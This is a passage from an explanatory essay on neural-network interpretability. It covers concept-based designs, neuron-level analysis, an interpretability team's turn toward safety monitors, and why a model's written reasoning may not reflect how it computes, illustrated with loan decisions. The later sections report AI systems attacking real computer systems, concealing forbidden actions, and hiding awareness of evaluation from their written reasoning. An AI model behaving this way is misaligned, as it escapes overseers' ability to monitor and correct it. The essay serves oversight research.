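| Concept bottleneck | Only from concepts to answer, and only with few concepts | Partial, because names can hide leakage | Only for a final linear step fitted separately |
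| ProtoPNet | Only the final sum of similarities | Partial, because the reason for a match is unclear | Only for the final step, with the rest of the network fixed |
| Steerling-8B | At most the final sum for one token | Partial, because concepts have descriptions but other parts also contribute | No |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Some circuits, but not the whole model | Partial, with reliable rules for a minority of weights | No |

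None of the four designs is a white box in the way a short scoring system is. The first three attach a readable last stage to an ordinary network. Users can dispute a concept or a comparison, which is useful, but they can't follow how the network arrived at it. The weight-sparse transformer is the only design meant to make the earlier stages readable too, and this takes far more computation than the other three need.

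None of the four is algorithmically transparent as a whole, because all rely on deep learning. Two training runs can also produce networks with different internal parts, so a hospital that retrains such a model may have to check the model's concepts or circuits again from the beginning.

### Reading a finished network

Mechanistic interpretability examines a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to work out how it computes its output. It therefore has much more information to use than LIME and SHAP, which typically need only a model's inputs and outputs. It is still a post hoc method, because the network was not constrained to be readable.

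For years, many researchers thought single neurons were hopeless to interpret, since one neuron can respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in each neuron. Researchers therefore trained additional models, such as sparse autoencoders, to convert a network's activity into a longer list of simpler features.

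Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that researchers misread the early evidence and can already understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from a language model with 35 billion parameters. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function. Given short descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

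Even a description that accurate is incomplete. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the description correctly classifies 95% of the passages in which it fires strongly and 95% of those in which it doesn't. Applied to 1,000 ordinary passages, the description would wrongly flag about 50 and probably identify the one in which the neuron fires strongly. It may still describe what the neuron mostly does, but it can't replace the neuron. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a person would still have to work out how an enormous number of them combine to produce one answer.

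Partial knowledge can still be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. The paper also found that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous information seemed to hide the information instead of removing it, which ordinary tests of the model's answers could easily miss.

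A convincing explanation of a neural network may be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks whose weights are random. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to find signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Anyone who uses such a method should also run it on a random network, and distrust any finding that appears there too.

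A readable substitute for parts of a network can match the network's output without showing how the network computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that builds such substitutes. In a toy network whose workings the researchers knew, the tool could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations, which matched the output but left out the intermediate steps. Someone auditing a loan model this way might conclude that it used income directly, when it had first used income to estimate something else.

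### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had tried to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but that a complete account has proved difficult. Over the past year the team has instead prioritized work that could improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes models at other levels of detail.

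Several of the reasons concern current models. Claude and other AI systems have taken unwanted actions, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Investigators need to find out what led to a particular action, and they can't wait for a theory of the whole network. The team also expects problems to become harder to catch by reading what models write.

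Translating internal activity into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to convert a set of internal activations into a written description, and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewarded both copies for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the reward doesn't directly require them to be readable or true, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on deployed models, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

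Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress directly, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither decision proves that a full account is impossible, and Cammarata's essay shows that some specialists have become more hopeful. But these teams have unusually good access to large models, and their choices are a strong reason not to approve a black box now in the expectation that someone will soon be able to explain it completely. A monitor that detects some dangerous behaviour is useful, but it does not meet the principle of interpretability.

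### Why written reasoning isn't enough

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read these steps, and they often help the model reach a better answer, but they don't make the model a white box. The steps are themselves output, which the network computes through the same opaque weights as the answer, and the network can also do computation that never appears in the text.

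When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where its internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated, but its written output didn't mention this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models may therefore reveal less in what they write.

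A language model's explanation can be sound without describing what caused its answer. If a model writes a mathematical proof, a mathematician can check every line, and the proof is equally good however the network produced it. But if a model refuses a woman a loan and explains that she missed two payments, checking the explanation doesn't show whether the model would have accepted her without them. The missed payments may be real, and a good reason to refuse her, but the model might have relied on her postcode and then written a more acceptable reason.

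A lender can test a language model's written reasons for a decision as it would test any black box, by changing one fact and running the model again, several times if its answers vary. If changing only the postcode changes the decision but the written reasons never mention the postcode, the reasons are incomplete. Passing a few such tests doesn't show that the reasons are the principles "actually applied", which a lender in Europe has to describe.

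A lender could let a scoring system make the decision and have a language model turn the table of points into a clear letter. Staff or simple software can check that the letter gives the right features and numbers. If the language model gets one wrong, the lender can correct the letter, and the applicant can still check the decision against the table.
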